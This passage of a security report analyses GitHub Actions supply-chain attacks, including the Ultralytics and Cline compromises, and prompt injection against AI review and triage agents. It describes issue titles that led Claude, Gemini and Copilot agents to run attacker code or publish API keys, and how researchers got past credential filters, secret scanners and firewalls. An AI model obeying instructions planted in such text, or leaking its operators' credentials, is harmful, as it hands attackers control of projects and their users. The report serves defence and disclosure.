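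This is the least selective of the fixes. It blocks a labelling workflow that never touches the contributor's code as well as one that runs the code, and leaves the owner to tell them apart. Fiedler and Larson addressed their post partly to maintainers whom the announcement "fills with dread", and their own progress suggests how much work the change involved. They had set policies for the PSF's organisations, but on 18 November Larson was still moving the last few repositories in the python organisation off insecure triggers before he could turn its policy on. Both men's jobs at the PSF have outside funding, which a project run by two volunteers in the evenings does not have.

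Others had already gone further than GitHub. Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers, complains of GitHub Actions' "poor security defaults" and forbids many of the dangerous triggers in its own projects. LeMagIT's *GitHub décline son arsenal pour limiter les attaques de type « Pwn Request »* (2026) says GitHub's measures will work only if the whole ecosystem adopts them. That seems right for the optional rules but less convincing for the default block, whose main advantage is that it protects projects even if their maintainers do nothing.

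### Why the flaw lasted

The checkout action began blocking the pattern about five years after the Lab warned about it. GitHub had reason to hesitate, because some projects need to handle fork code with elevated trust. GitHub's example is a coverage report (a measure of how much of the code the tests exercise) that depends on a private registry. GitHub was also wary of breaking existing workflows, which is why, according to Houwing, its default on workflow approvals is permissive.

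But that reason applies much more strongly to the default block than to the checkout change. Version 7 tests for roughly the pattern that the Lab identified in 2021, and it lets users opt out. GitHub could probably have shipped something like it years earlier, before the attacks began. Socket (2026) titled its report on the change "GitHub Finally Blocks a Long-Known pull_request_target Risk". *GitHub Actions is a trap* reports that in April 2026 the checkout step still saved the job token to disk by default, although a request to change this had been open since 2021.

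In the meantime, each workflow had to be fixed by its own author, and few maintainers had acted even on the individual reports from Muralee and colleagues. GitHub, however, applied default-branch sourcing to every repository on GitHub.com on one day. The newer defaults apply even to abandoned and half-maintained projects that advice would never reach, though it is too early to say how many attacks they will prevent.

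### Agents that review fork pull requests

The ordinary trigger withholds the model's key from workflow runs on pull requests from forks. A maintainer who wants an agent to review pull requests therefore has to either limit it to those from collaborators, which makes it much less useful, or start it with a trigger that supplies the key. `pull_request_target` is the obvious choice, and Isbarov and colleagues used it in their tests. Starting the agent from a comment or a chained workflow would also supply the key, with the same exposure to pwn requests.

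A maintainer might also be able to avoid storing a key. GitHub now lets its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, run in a workflow using the built-in job token. That would remove this reason to use the riskier trigger only if the restricted token given to a fork's run can be used to call the model, and it doesn't help with agents from other companies.

Once an agent runs under `pull_request_target`, a reviewer can no longer tell from the workflow file whether any step executes the fork's code. An agent with a shell may reasonably decide to run the tests to judge a contribution, even though the file contains no test command. Removing the shell helps, but it doesn't prevent prompt injection or configuration-file injection, in which the agent loads a file from the pull request as if the repository's owner had written it.

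Some of these fixes work less well for agents than for scripts. Taking the workflow file from the default branch protects both equally, since a stranger still can't rewrite the prompt or the permissions in that file. The restriction on `actions/checkout` protects less, because an agent can bypass it by reading the proposed changes through GitHub's API or fetching them with a command-line tool. The default block stops the agent, but the owner who installed the agent has good reason to allow its workflow again. GitHub lets the owner exempt a single file and keep the block for the rest of the repository, but the exempted workflow would be the one whose actions nobody can predict by reading the file.

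The block mostly doesn't apply to triage agents, because issues and comments trigger them. An April 2026 attack on the Python package elementary-data shows some of what these triggers can expose, though it needed no language model. According to Fiedler and Larson, one of the project's workflows put the text of comments straight into a shell script. By posting a single comment, a stranger got control of a token with write access, then used it to add a malicious file and start the project's own release pipeline. *github actions is the weakest link* reports that a credential-stealing package was on PyPI within ten minutes, without a maintainer accepting anything. Neither the default block nor the new checkout action would have prevented this.

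An owner can ban the comment trigger with an event rule, as Fiedler and Larson advise for triggers of this kind, but the rule would disable a triage agent that answers comments. GitHub says only that it may explore hardening other events in future releases. Until it does, how well these agents are protected depends on which secrets and token permissions each workflow author chooses, as it did for `pull_request_target` in 2021.

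## Releases compromised through a shared cache: Ultralytics and Cline

In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, set up an agent to triage issues opened in its repository. Two months later, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The attacker's most likely route closely resembles the attack on Ultralytics a year earlier, which needed no language model. In both, an outsider submits text that gives them control of a CI run that isn't meant to publish anything, then uses a shared cache to compromise a run that is.

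### How a cache connects two runs

A workflow stores files in a cache under a name called a key, and a later run can retrieve them with the same key. Cline's nightly workflow, which published a test version, computed its keys from the list of packages the project depends on, so it reused the stored files only if that list had not changed. The stored files could still be something other than those packages, because anyone who can write to the cache can put other files under a matching key.

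In GitHub Actions, workflows that run on the default branch share one cache, including those triggered by an issue, a schedule or `pull_request_target`. As Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection*, any of them could write to the cache, even if the workflow file never mentioned caching. The job token's permissions made no difference, because GitHub issued a separate cache credential. The job token in Cline's triage run could only read the code and write to issues, so a reviewer checking its permissions would have seen no sign that the run could affect a release.

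GitHub does not let a run overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes the least recently used entries when the cache grows too large. Once the original entry is gone, an attacker can save a new one under the same key. Khan says this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began deleting entries immediately instead of once a day.

After that, the attacker only has to wait for the release run to restore the altered files and execute them with its own credentials, which the weaker run never had.

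### Ultralytics, December 2024

Houwing recounts that the attack on Ultralytics began with script injection through a pull request's branch name. The attacker used this access to poison the cache, and the project's own release workflow then built two malicious versions from it.

William Woodruff, an engineering director at the security company Trail of Bits, noted that people had documented this kind of entry point since at least 2021. The action responsible had an injection flaw of the same type earlier in 2024. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) includes his comments and a timeline from PyPI's audit logs.

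According to those logs, version 8.3.41 appeared on 4 December at 20:51 UTC and stayed up for more than 12 hours. One user noticed that the package didn't match the code on GitHub, and another reported that the update had pushed their processor usage to 100%. Version 8.3.42 appeared about three and a half hours after 8.3.41 was removed, and stayed up for an hour. Its release suggests that removing the first package had left the poisoned cache in place.

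Ultralytics then stopped automatic deployments and released a clean version, 8.3.43, the same day, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. But on 7 December the attacker published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* reports that these were uploaded to PyPI without going through GitHub Actions. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces them to an unrevoked API token that the project's workflow could still read.

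The token may have been left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, a package registry accepts a short-lived credential issued to a particular workflow, so the project doesn't have to store a password or token. Ultralytics hadn't deleted the old token when it turned trusted publishing on, so the token still worked.

The attacker may also have had more access than the cache provided. Somebody had changed workflows from the account UltralyticsAssistant, and Khan concluded that the attacker must have held one of its credentials. He advised Ultralytics to assume that all its secrets were compromised, and said he was "shocked" that it had not immediately replaced them all.

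All four versions installed a cryptocurrency miner. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) identified it as XMRig in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*. They thought the number of victims could be substantial but gave no count. Woodruff called Ultralytics "very lucky" that the attacker had only added a miner. The same access could have delivered software that stole users' passwords.

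Glenn Jocher, the company's chief executive, described the attack as sophisticated and said it had bypassed PyPI's provenance signing. Woodruff disagreed on both points. PyPI accepts attestations, which are signed statements linking a package to the workflow and commit that produced it. The attestations on the first two malicious versions were valid because the real workflow had built them. They helped investigators rule out a stolen token for those two versions and look for the fault in the build. The last two versions had no attestations, which showed that they had come from somewhere else.

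### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline added its triage workflow on 21 December 2025. The workflow ran Anthropic's Claude Code Action, let anyone with a GitHub account start it (a setting discussed in "Checks on who may start an agent"), and gave the agent a shell. It also placed the issue's title directly in the prompt. Khan found that a title containing instructions could get the agent to install a package that ran the attacker's code. He tested this on a copy of the repository with Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline's workflow specified, and the model followed the instructions every time.

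Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times by 7 February. He got no substantive reply and published his findings on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the maintainers removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. They also stopped using caches in the workflows that publish releases and began replacing their credentials.

Cline distributes its software through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and two marketplaces for code editor extensions. It replaced the marketplace tokens, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. The maintainers checked their work on npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which listed none as active, but Cline says the exposed token did not appear there.

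On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. He forwarded the information to Cline, which gave the company another chance to catch the mistake. Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every previously issued token.

On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, somebody used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, without asking the user. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. An ordinary account had published it without an attestation. Cline released a clean version at 19:23 and deprecated 2.3.0 a few minutes later. By then people had downloaded it about 4,000 times. The incident did not affect Cline's extensions for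 the VS Code and JetBrains editors (The Hacker News, 2026).

Security companies disagreed about how serious the Cline attack was. Likhith called OpenClaw a particularly dangerous payload because it can control much of the user's machine and run permanently in the background. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, judged the impact low because the release did not install or start that background service, and compared the attack to a prank. Plate's assessment fits the facts better, since Cline found that the package was identical to the previous version except for the added installation command. But as with Ultralytics, the attacker chose the payload and could have chosen a much worse one.

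### What is known about the Cline attacker's route

Cline has said that the attacker used the exposed npm token, and the registry's records confirm it. How the attacker got the token is less certain. Cline's account confirms that an attacker *could* have gone from the triage agent through the cache to the nightly workflow, which held the token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly" did so.

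The best evidence for the cache-poisoning step in this route comes from Cline's own pipeline. Between 31 January and 3 February, several nightly runs failed in a way that Khan recognised from an open-source tool he had written to demonstrate cache poisoning. He concluded that someone had apparently poisoned Cline's caches, perhaps with his tool. He could not tell whether the attacker had got in through the triage agent, though he considered it the most obvious path.

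There is also evidence that someone tried the first step. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure. An account called glthub-actions had opened the issue and closely modelled its title on one of Khan's tests. Khan had run those tests in a public repository, so the attacker probably found them there. Khan has denied owning the account. According to Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw*, he also said he had not conducted overt testing on Cline's own repository.

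Bargury found that the same account had tried a branch-name injection, the entry point used against Ultralytics, a day before it targeted the agent. That earlier attempt was against a test repository where the software company New Relic invited people to look for flaws. Bargury took this as a sign that whoever controlled the account was a bug hunter, for whom a triage agent was probably just another way into a pipeline.

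The archive records the issue but not what the agent did with it, and Bargury could not recover the attacker's deleted scripts. The archive also does not connect the account to the person who published the release three weeks later, though the timing makes a connection plausible. Anyone who used the triage agent had to do so before Cline removed it on 9 February, half an hour after Khan's post, so the attacker probably knew of the flaw before the post. The nightly failures also began three days after the issue. But somebody else could have stolen the token, or the same person could have found another way in.

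### The two routes side by side

The table uses the likely route for Cline. Only the use of the token in its last row is confirmed.

| Stage | Ultralytics | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text becomes a command | The shell runs part of a branch name | The agent follows instructions in an issue's title |
| The weak run alters the shared cache | It plants files for the release workflow | It plants files for the nightly release workflow |
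| A release workflow restores the cache | It builds two malicious versions | It exposes the publishing tokens |
| A token remains valid after the attack is discovered | The attacker uploads two more versions | The attacker uploads one version |

The flaws in the two attacks differ only in the first row. Once the attacker's code was running, it made no difference whether a shell or a model had started it. The later flaws belong to two of the older classes: influence passed between runs and excess authority.

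The attackers used the cache for somewhat different purposes. At Ultralytics, the poisoned files altered the product. Cline's production workflow didn't restore caches, so the attackers went through the nightly workflow. Khan points out that the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The two marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that its production workflow required a maintainer's approval, but a token holder could publish without running that workflow.

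The remedies for the first stage differ as well. Putting the stranger's text in an environment variable would have protected Ultralytics but not Cline (see "Secrets leaked by review and triage agents"). Khan advised Cline to remove the agent's shell and file-editing tools, since triage only requires reading files and running a few GitHub commands. That would probably have stopped the published attack even if the model had tried to follow the instructions in the title.

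### Which later remedies would have worked

The remedies for the later stages don't depend on how well a model resists instructions. Several became available only after both incidents, so the table shows what each would have done if it had been in place.

| Remedy | Ultralytics: releases built from the cache | Ultralytics: releases uploaded with a token | Cline: release of 17 February |
|---|---|---|---|
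| Read-only caches for untrusted triggers | Stopped | Uncertain | Stopped, if the attacker used the triage agent |
| Trusted publishing, with stored tokens disabled | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Staged npm publishing | Does not apply to PyPI | Does not apply to PyPI | Stopped, if the old token could not publish directly |
| Complete revocation after discovery | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

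The Ultralytics entry is uncertain because little is known about when the attacker obtained the token. A read-only cache might have protected the token if it leaked from the release workflow, but it would have made no difference if the attacker got the token through the first run or the bot account.

### Read-only caches

On 26 June 2026, GitHub stopped letting many runs that outsiders can trigger write to the default branch's cache. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), the restriction applies when someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event and the run uses the default branch's code and cache. These runs can still restore files from the cache, but if one tries to save files, GitHub logs a warning and the job continues without saving them.

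The Ultralytics workflow ran under `pull_request_target`, which GitHub names as one of the affected triggers. Cline's workflow ran when someone opened an issue, a trigger that also meets both conditions. The restriction would therefore have blocked each attack route at its second stage. It applies automatically on GitHub.com, so it would have protected Cline even while Khan's messages went unanswered. The restriction is only a small inconvenience, since a project that relied on such a run to fill its cache can save the files from another workflow, such as one that starts on a push.

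The restriction depends on which event started the run, however, and an agent may read a stranger's text during a run that no stranger started. Scheduled workflows keep full access to the cache, so a triage agent that reads the day's new issues every night could still write to it, even though it reads the same titles as an agent triggered by each new issue. A fixed script rarely creates this problem because it usually handles only the event that started it.

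Another gap is that a trusted workflow may install a tampered dependency, whose code can then write to the cache with that workflow's access. Gooding describes this risk, drawing on Khan's earlier research. Khan advised Cline not to restore caches in any workflow that holds publishing secrets, which covers both gaps. The build takes a few minutes longer, but the release no longer depends on files cached by another run.

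### Publishing without stored tokens

GitHub calls removing long-lived credentials from pipelines the "number one thing" a project can do to disrupt these attacks. Ultralytics shows the limits of that advice, because it already used trusted publishing and the poisoned releases went out through it. PyPI correctly verified that the right workflow was publishing, but that workflow was building from altered files.

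A larger attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, followed the same pattern on 11 May 2026. According to InfoQ (2026), the attackers combined an unsafe `pull_request_target` workflow with a poisoned cache and took short-lived publishing credentials from the running job. They released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, without stealing any stored npm credentials. Short-lived credentials offer little protection if the attacker's code is already running in the job that receives them.

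Trusted publishing is more useful against a leaked token that is used later, if the project also disables publishing with tokens. Cline seems not to have done this. Plate found in npm's records that a nightly build from around the time of the attack had used trusted publishing, while the unauthorised release had used a stored token.

Cline had probably begun switching to the newer method only recently, though the sources conflict. Likhith says that all earlier legitimate releases used it, but Cline told Khan on 11 February that its organisation's accounts had published all 41 versions then on npm. According to The Hacker News, Cline's security advisory also lists support for short-lived credentials among the changes made in response. The old token still worked, as it had at Ultralytics.

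Attestations likewise helped against the stolen Cline token but would not help against a poisoned cache. Someone installing the package would see a valid attestation and could not inspect the cache, so they would have no practical way to notice the poisoning.

### Staged publishing and delayed installation

In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing. A workflow uploads a finished package to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) recommends combining this with trusted publishing, so that the workflow's short-lived credential can only add packages to the queue. An attacker who took over the release job would still need a maintainer to approve the package.

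For TanStack, this would have required a person to approve the attackers' 84 versions, which no maintainer expected. It would have protected Cline only if the forgotten token had also lost permission to publish directly. The feature is optional, and restricting the workflow does not restrict a separate credential that bypasses it.

The approval would have helped less against releases like the first two from Ultralytics, even if PyPI had offered it. Their source code on GitHub looked normal, and only the built package contained the malicious code. A maintainer who expected a release and checked only the version number and the source would probably have approved it. A maintainer who has to approve a nightly release every day may also stop looking closely.

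Other changes protect the people who install packages. GitHub announced that version 12 of npm would turn off installation scripts by default. The Cline release used such a script to install OpenClaw, so with that setting it would have needed the user's approval. Since July 2026, GitHub's update service, Dependabot, has waited three days before proposing a routine update. That delay would have been long enough to avoid the Cline release, which was deprecated in about eight hours, and the first two compromised Ultralytics releases, the longer-lived of which lasted just over twelve. The delay doesn't protect people who install a package directly.

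### Complete revocation

Replacing every exposed credential would have prevented the second pair of Ultralytics releases and the only unauthorised Cline release, and it required no new technology. PyPI advises projects to replace all long-lived secrets after a compromise, because an attacker has probably copied every secret the pipeline could read.

Revoking old credentials is harder than the advice suggests. Ultralytics had a token that it may no longer have needed, and Cline had one that did not appear on the page where it checked its tokens. In response to the Ultralytics problem, PyPI proposed detecting tokens that go unused while a project publishes by other means. GitHub's newer tools for revoking credentials in bulk cover only GitHub's own credentials, so they would not have found Cline's npm token. Trying the old credential and confirming that the registry rejects it is more reliable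 than checking a list of active tokens.

Revoking a stolen credential also leaves the attacker time to use it first. If the attacker did get Cline's token around the end of January, they had about a week to publish with it before Cline began replacing credentials. Removing the triage workflow after Khan's first report would have closed that route almost four weeks before the suspicious issue appeared. Cline later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

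## Secrets leaked by review and triage agents

Khan's test attack on Cline used the triage agent to run an outsider's code. An agent can also leak credentials without running outside code, if it can read a secret and post text where the attacker will see it. Researchers demonstrated such leaks with agents from Google, Anthropic and GitHub in two disclosures, PromptPwnd in December 2025 and Comment and Control in April 2026.

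### PromptPwnd and Google's triage agent

In *PromptPwnd*, Daelman described a pattern that researchers at the security company Aikido had found in GitHub and GitLab pipelines. A workflow puts the text of an issue, pull request or commit message into a model's prompt, and gives the model tools and a privileged token. Daelman lists four affected products: Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, which lets a workflow step call a model.

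The four differ in how exposed they are. By default, Claude Code and Codex don't run for users without write access, and Codex becomes vulnerable only if the maintainer loosens a second setting too. AI Inference becomes dangerous mainly when the maintainer turns on its connector to GitHub's own tools.

Daelman's most detailed evidence comes from Google's own Gemini CLI repository, where an agent triaged new issues. The agent had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a job token that could write to issues and pull requests. Its list of permitted tools contained four shell commands, for printing text and for viewing, editing and commenting on issues. Aikido tested the workflow on a private copy with test credentials. The researchers submitted a bug report with added instructions, and the agent edited the issue to display the API key and the job token in its body. Google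 fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

Daelman also writes that at least five Fortune 500 companies are "impacted", and that many others probably are, but he names none of them. He says that only some of the workflows have confirmed exploit paths, and that some of the attacks require a collaborator's permissions. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reports that Aikido was withholding some evidence while it worked with affected companies, which is a normal reason to withhold it. Without that evidence, though, readers can't tell whether a stranger could have taken credentials from the five companies or whether their workflow files merely matched the pattern. Aikido also sells a scanner that looks for the pattern. The Gemini finding is much stronger evidence, because Google accepted the report and changed the workflow.

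### Comment and Control

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, had privately reported a similar flaw to Anthropic two months before Aikido published. He then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to try the same approach on other agents. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes attacks on three products. The title is a pun on "command and control", the channel an attacker uses to direct a compromised machine. GitHub served as that channel in these attacks.

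Guan started with Claude Code Security Review, an action that asks Claude to look for vulnerabilities in a pull request. The action copied the pull request's title into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools, and let any command the agent ran inherit the job's credentials. According to *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), Guan's first report, in October 2025, showed only that a title could make Claude run a harmless command and present the output as a security finding. Anthropic asked whether the technique could reach credentials, and he showed that it could.

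A stranger could use this attack only against repositories that gave fork pull requests access to secrets, for example through `pull_request_target`. Guan acknowledges this precondition, which the headlines left out.

Google's Gemini CLI Action needed no such exception because it handled issues. The researchers wrote an issue title and then a series of comments, and the agent posted its API key in a public reply. Guan doesn't say when he reported this to Google, so it is unclear whether the attack worked despite the fix that followed PromptPwnd.

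GitHub's Copilot Agent, which takes an assigned issue and opens a pull request to resolve it, was better defended. GitHub had added a filter that removed credentials from the agent's shell, a scanner that checked commits for secrets, and a firewall. Guan got past all three:

- The filter covered the shell but not other processes on the same machine, which still held the credentials and which the shell could inspect.
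- The scanner recognised secrets by their usual format, so it missed them in an altered form.
- The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, because the agent delivers its work there.

The Copilot attack worked only if a person assigned the issue to the agent. That person would have seen only an innocent request, because the instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display.

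| Agent | Attacker's text | Where the credentials appeared | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Review comment and workflow log | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Issue comment | $1,337 | Added warnings to the model's instructions |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Undisplayed text in an issue | File in the agent's pull request | $500 | Called it a known limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

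The bounties are a poor guide to severity. Anthropic paid the least, yet it rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale.

In each of these attacks, and in Aikido's, an outsider's text entered the prompt of an agent that had tools and credentials, and the credentials leaked through GitHub's own comments, issues, logs or pull requests. Restricting which servers a runner can contact would have stopped none of these leaks, because the runner has to be able to reach GitHub, though it is a sensible precaution for ordinary workflows. The leaked job token is less valuable than a model provider's API key, because the token soon expires, while the key typically works until its owner revokes it, and the owner pays for whatever the attacker does with it.

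### Quoting text for a shell and for a model

The workflow in Google's repository already kept the issue's title and body in environment variables, the standard remedy for script injection. Daelman points out that this doesn't prevent prompt injection.

The remedy works in a shell because the shell decides which words in a script are commands and which are arguments before it replaces variables with their values. If a variable is in quotation marks, its value stays a single argument whatever characters it contains, so the shell doesn't run a command contained in a title. A maintainer can undo this protection by passing the value to a second program that evaluates it, as gajira-comment did, but a reviewer can find that mistake by reading the code. Owen (2026) similarly notes in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* that the shell commands someone hid in posts to 61 repositories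 in September 2026 could run only where a workflow pasted the text directly into shell code.

A language model has no equivalent step, because it receives the title and the maintainer's instructions as one sequence of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers three kinds of mitigation: detecting injection attempts, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking which text is data. It describes all three as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't inherently make one. The agency therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is.

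Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* paraphrases this as saying such mitigations are "doomed to failure". That is too strong if failure means having no effect. Training and warnings can make an attack succeed less often, and Isbarov and colleagues measured how much this varies between models (see "Live tests of attacks and defences: GitInject"). But training and warnings can't guarantee the result for the next issue.

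Delimiters, the markers placed around outside text, have the same weakness. A Gemini prompt in a repository belonging to Flutter, Google's app-building toolkit, tells the model to wrap anything it reads from a file in delimiters "internally". By then the model has already read the file, and nothing outside the model checks whether it respects the markers. An outsider can also imitate a prompt's structure. Lyons reports that Guan's team overrode Gemini's safety instructions partly by adding a fake section to the text the agent read. A workflow could make its markers harder to forge by randomizing them for each run, but the model might still follow an instruction inside correctly marked text.

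An attacker can open many issues for free, so a low chance of success per issue is weaker protection than a guarantee. Suppose good warnings reduce an attack's chance of success to 1% per issue. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who opened 100 issues would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. All 100 would fail against a correctly quoted shell variable. Real attempts aren't independent. The attacker can learn from each failure, which raises the odds, but a maintainer may also notice the flood of strange issues and block the account.

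### Passing an issue number instead of the text

A maintainer might try to avoid the problem by putting only the issue's number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a tool, so that the prompt the workflow assembles contains nothing a stranger wrote. Passing only the number is enough in GitHub's labelling tutorial, where the script never reads the issue.

When an agent fetches an issue, the stranger's text reaches the model just as it would have if it had been in the prompt. Daelman reports that in Aikido's tests of Claude Code, with the check on who may start it turned off, it was "almost always possible" to leak a privileged job token, even when Claude had gathered the text itself. He doesn't give the number of trials, so the success rate is unknown, but even one success shows that moving the text out of the initial prompt doesn't reliably stop the model from following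 instructions in it.

The change may still reduce the risk a little. Developers can train a model to trust a tool's output less than its operator's prompt, and a separate fetching step is a convenient place for a filter, such as the lockdown mode in GitHub Next's tool. But the change also creates new problems. An agent that fetches its own material may also read the comments and linked issues. If a maintainer approved the run first, the stranger could edit the issue after the approval but before the agent fetches it. And a scanner that searches workflow files for titles pasted into prompts could wrongly mark the workflow as safe.

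### Fixes that leave the credentials in reach

Google's and Anthropic's fixes for Comment and Control changed little about what an agent could do. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google had added "guardrail prompts" to the model's instructions and left its tools unchanged. Anthropic had blocked the one command that his demonstration used. He had not attempted a full bypass of that fix, but he argues in *Comment and Control* that other commands give the same result. He also argues that a workflow should list the tools an agent may use and refuse everything else.

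A short list of allowed tools is clearly better than a shell with one command removed, but it isn't sufficient. Google's triage agent had such a list, and the four commands on it were enough to publish the API key. Almost any useful triage agent needs some way to write to an issue, so the maintainer has to protect the secrets rather than remove that access.

Keeping secrets away from the agent is difficult because the program that runs it needs an API key to call the model. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to keep such credentials out of the processes that the agent starts. According to Anthropic's *claude-code-action v1.0.77*, if a workflow lets people without write access start Claude, the action now removes Anthropic and cloud credentials from the environment of any process that Claude starts, such as a shell. The main process keeps them to call the model. The shell can still access the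 job token, so that helper scripts can use GitHub.

Microsoft's security researchers soon found that Claude's tool for reading files ran inside the main process, which still held the credentials, and that an injected instruction could make the tool read them (*Securing CI/CD in an agentic world*, 2026). Their test attack also got past GitHub's secret scanner and the model's tendency to withhold keys. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by blocking the tool from reading the sensitive system files. Copilot's filter had failed for nearly the same reason. Both companies had protected the shell but overlooked another way to reach the same credentials on the same machine. Keeping the credentials on a different machine or behind a separate service avoids this kind of oversight (see "GitHub Agentic Workflows and the GitLost leak").

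Microsoft's main advice is the Agents Rule of Two, under which no workflow should have all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Google's triage agent had all three. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers sabotage, because its third element includes changing things. Microsoft still recommends telling the model which text is untrusted and restricting it to one stated task, but only as an extra layer that blocks simple attacks and makes the agent more predictable.

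### Intended use and missing advisories

Anthropic told Guan that the security review action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In the action's documentation, *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, Anthropic now tells users to run it only on trusted pull requests and recommends requiring a maintainer's approval for every external contributor. Anthropic also advises all Claude Code users to avoid feeding untrusted content directly to the model.

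This is an honest account of what the model can withstand. However, Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* had promoted automated reviews as a way to catch vulnerabilities before they reach production, and the pull requests that most need such a review are arguably the ones from strangers. A maintainer who follows the documentation has to check a pull request for hidden instructions before letting the agent review it for vulnerabilities.

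When Lyons published her report on 15 April 2026, none of the three vendors had issued a public advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a software flaw. Guan told her he knew that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version, and that without an advisory they "may never know they are vulnerable". As with GitHub's checkout fix, users who had pinned a version as a precaution didn't receive the repair automatically, which made the lack of an advisory more harmful.

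The vendors did not respond to Lyons, but their approach is partly defensible. A CVE normally identifies a defect that a later version fixes, and no version of an agent fixes the model's susceptibility to prompt injection. GitHub made a similar point when it called the Copilot problem an "architectural limitation", after first closing Guan's report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. But the argument doesn't cover a filter that misses a process or an action that gives a reviewing agent unrestricted tools, because these are ordinary software defects with affected versions and possible fixes.

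Google published an advisory for a defect of that kind nine days after Lyons's article. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on shell commands when it ran in a mode that approves tool use automatically, so a workflow meant to allow one harmless command allowed any command. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and told users of older versions to upgrade and review their settings. The advisory also covered a flaw in how the tool trusted configuration files, and credited researchers at Novee and Pillar Security. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists it under CVE-2026-12537.

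Anthropic was slower to assign a CVE. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* describes another attack, which Novee presented in August 2026, in which text in a GitHub issue led Claude Code to expose GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Anthropic released several patches while the researchers were still reporting their findings, and assigned CVE-2026-54316 only afterwards.

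## Checks on who may start an agent

The simplest way to keep strangers from steering an agent is to refuse to run it for them. An actor check does this by testing who caused an event before the agent starts. Few AI actions include one (see "A survey of 13,392 AI-assisted workflows"). Anthropic's action for Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot coding agent both had actor checks, but researchers got past them. Anthropic's check accepted accounts it should have refused. GitHub's check correctly accepted the person who approved an issue, but the issue could still change between the approval and Copilot reading it.

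### Anthropic's check and bot accounts

Anthropic's action has two modes. In tag mode, it responds when somebody mentions Claude in an issue or comment. In agent mode, it carries out a prompt from the workflow file, for example to triage each new issue. Both modes checked whether the account that triggered the event had write access to the repository, but they exempted all GitHub Apps, the bot accounts that integrations use.

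The exception treated any app account as trusted. RyotaK (2026), a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that this looked reasonable because a repository's administrators normally choose which apps to install. But anyone can create an app and use it to open issues on a public repository where it isn't installed.

Tag mode also checked whether the account belonged to a human, but agent mode didn't, so a stranger could use an app to start the agent on text they chose. By default, the action could obtain a token with write access to code, issues and workflow files, and RyotaK found that a misled agent could leak the credentials needed to get it. Anthropic's repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action itself. RyotaK writes that this would have compromised every project using the action, though projects that referred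 to it by commit hash would have kept the old code.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic merged its *fix* (2026) three days later, adding the human test to agent mode. Anthropic had already written in its October 2025 *Security* guide that bots could not start the action by default, so the fix made the code match the documentation. The public description presents the change as a way to stop Claude's own commits from starting Claude again, which had led to bans for some users. It doesn't mention strangers' apps, so a maintainer who read it would have had little reason to update quickly.

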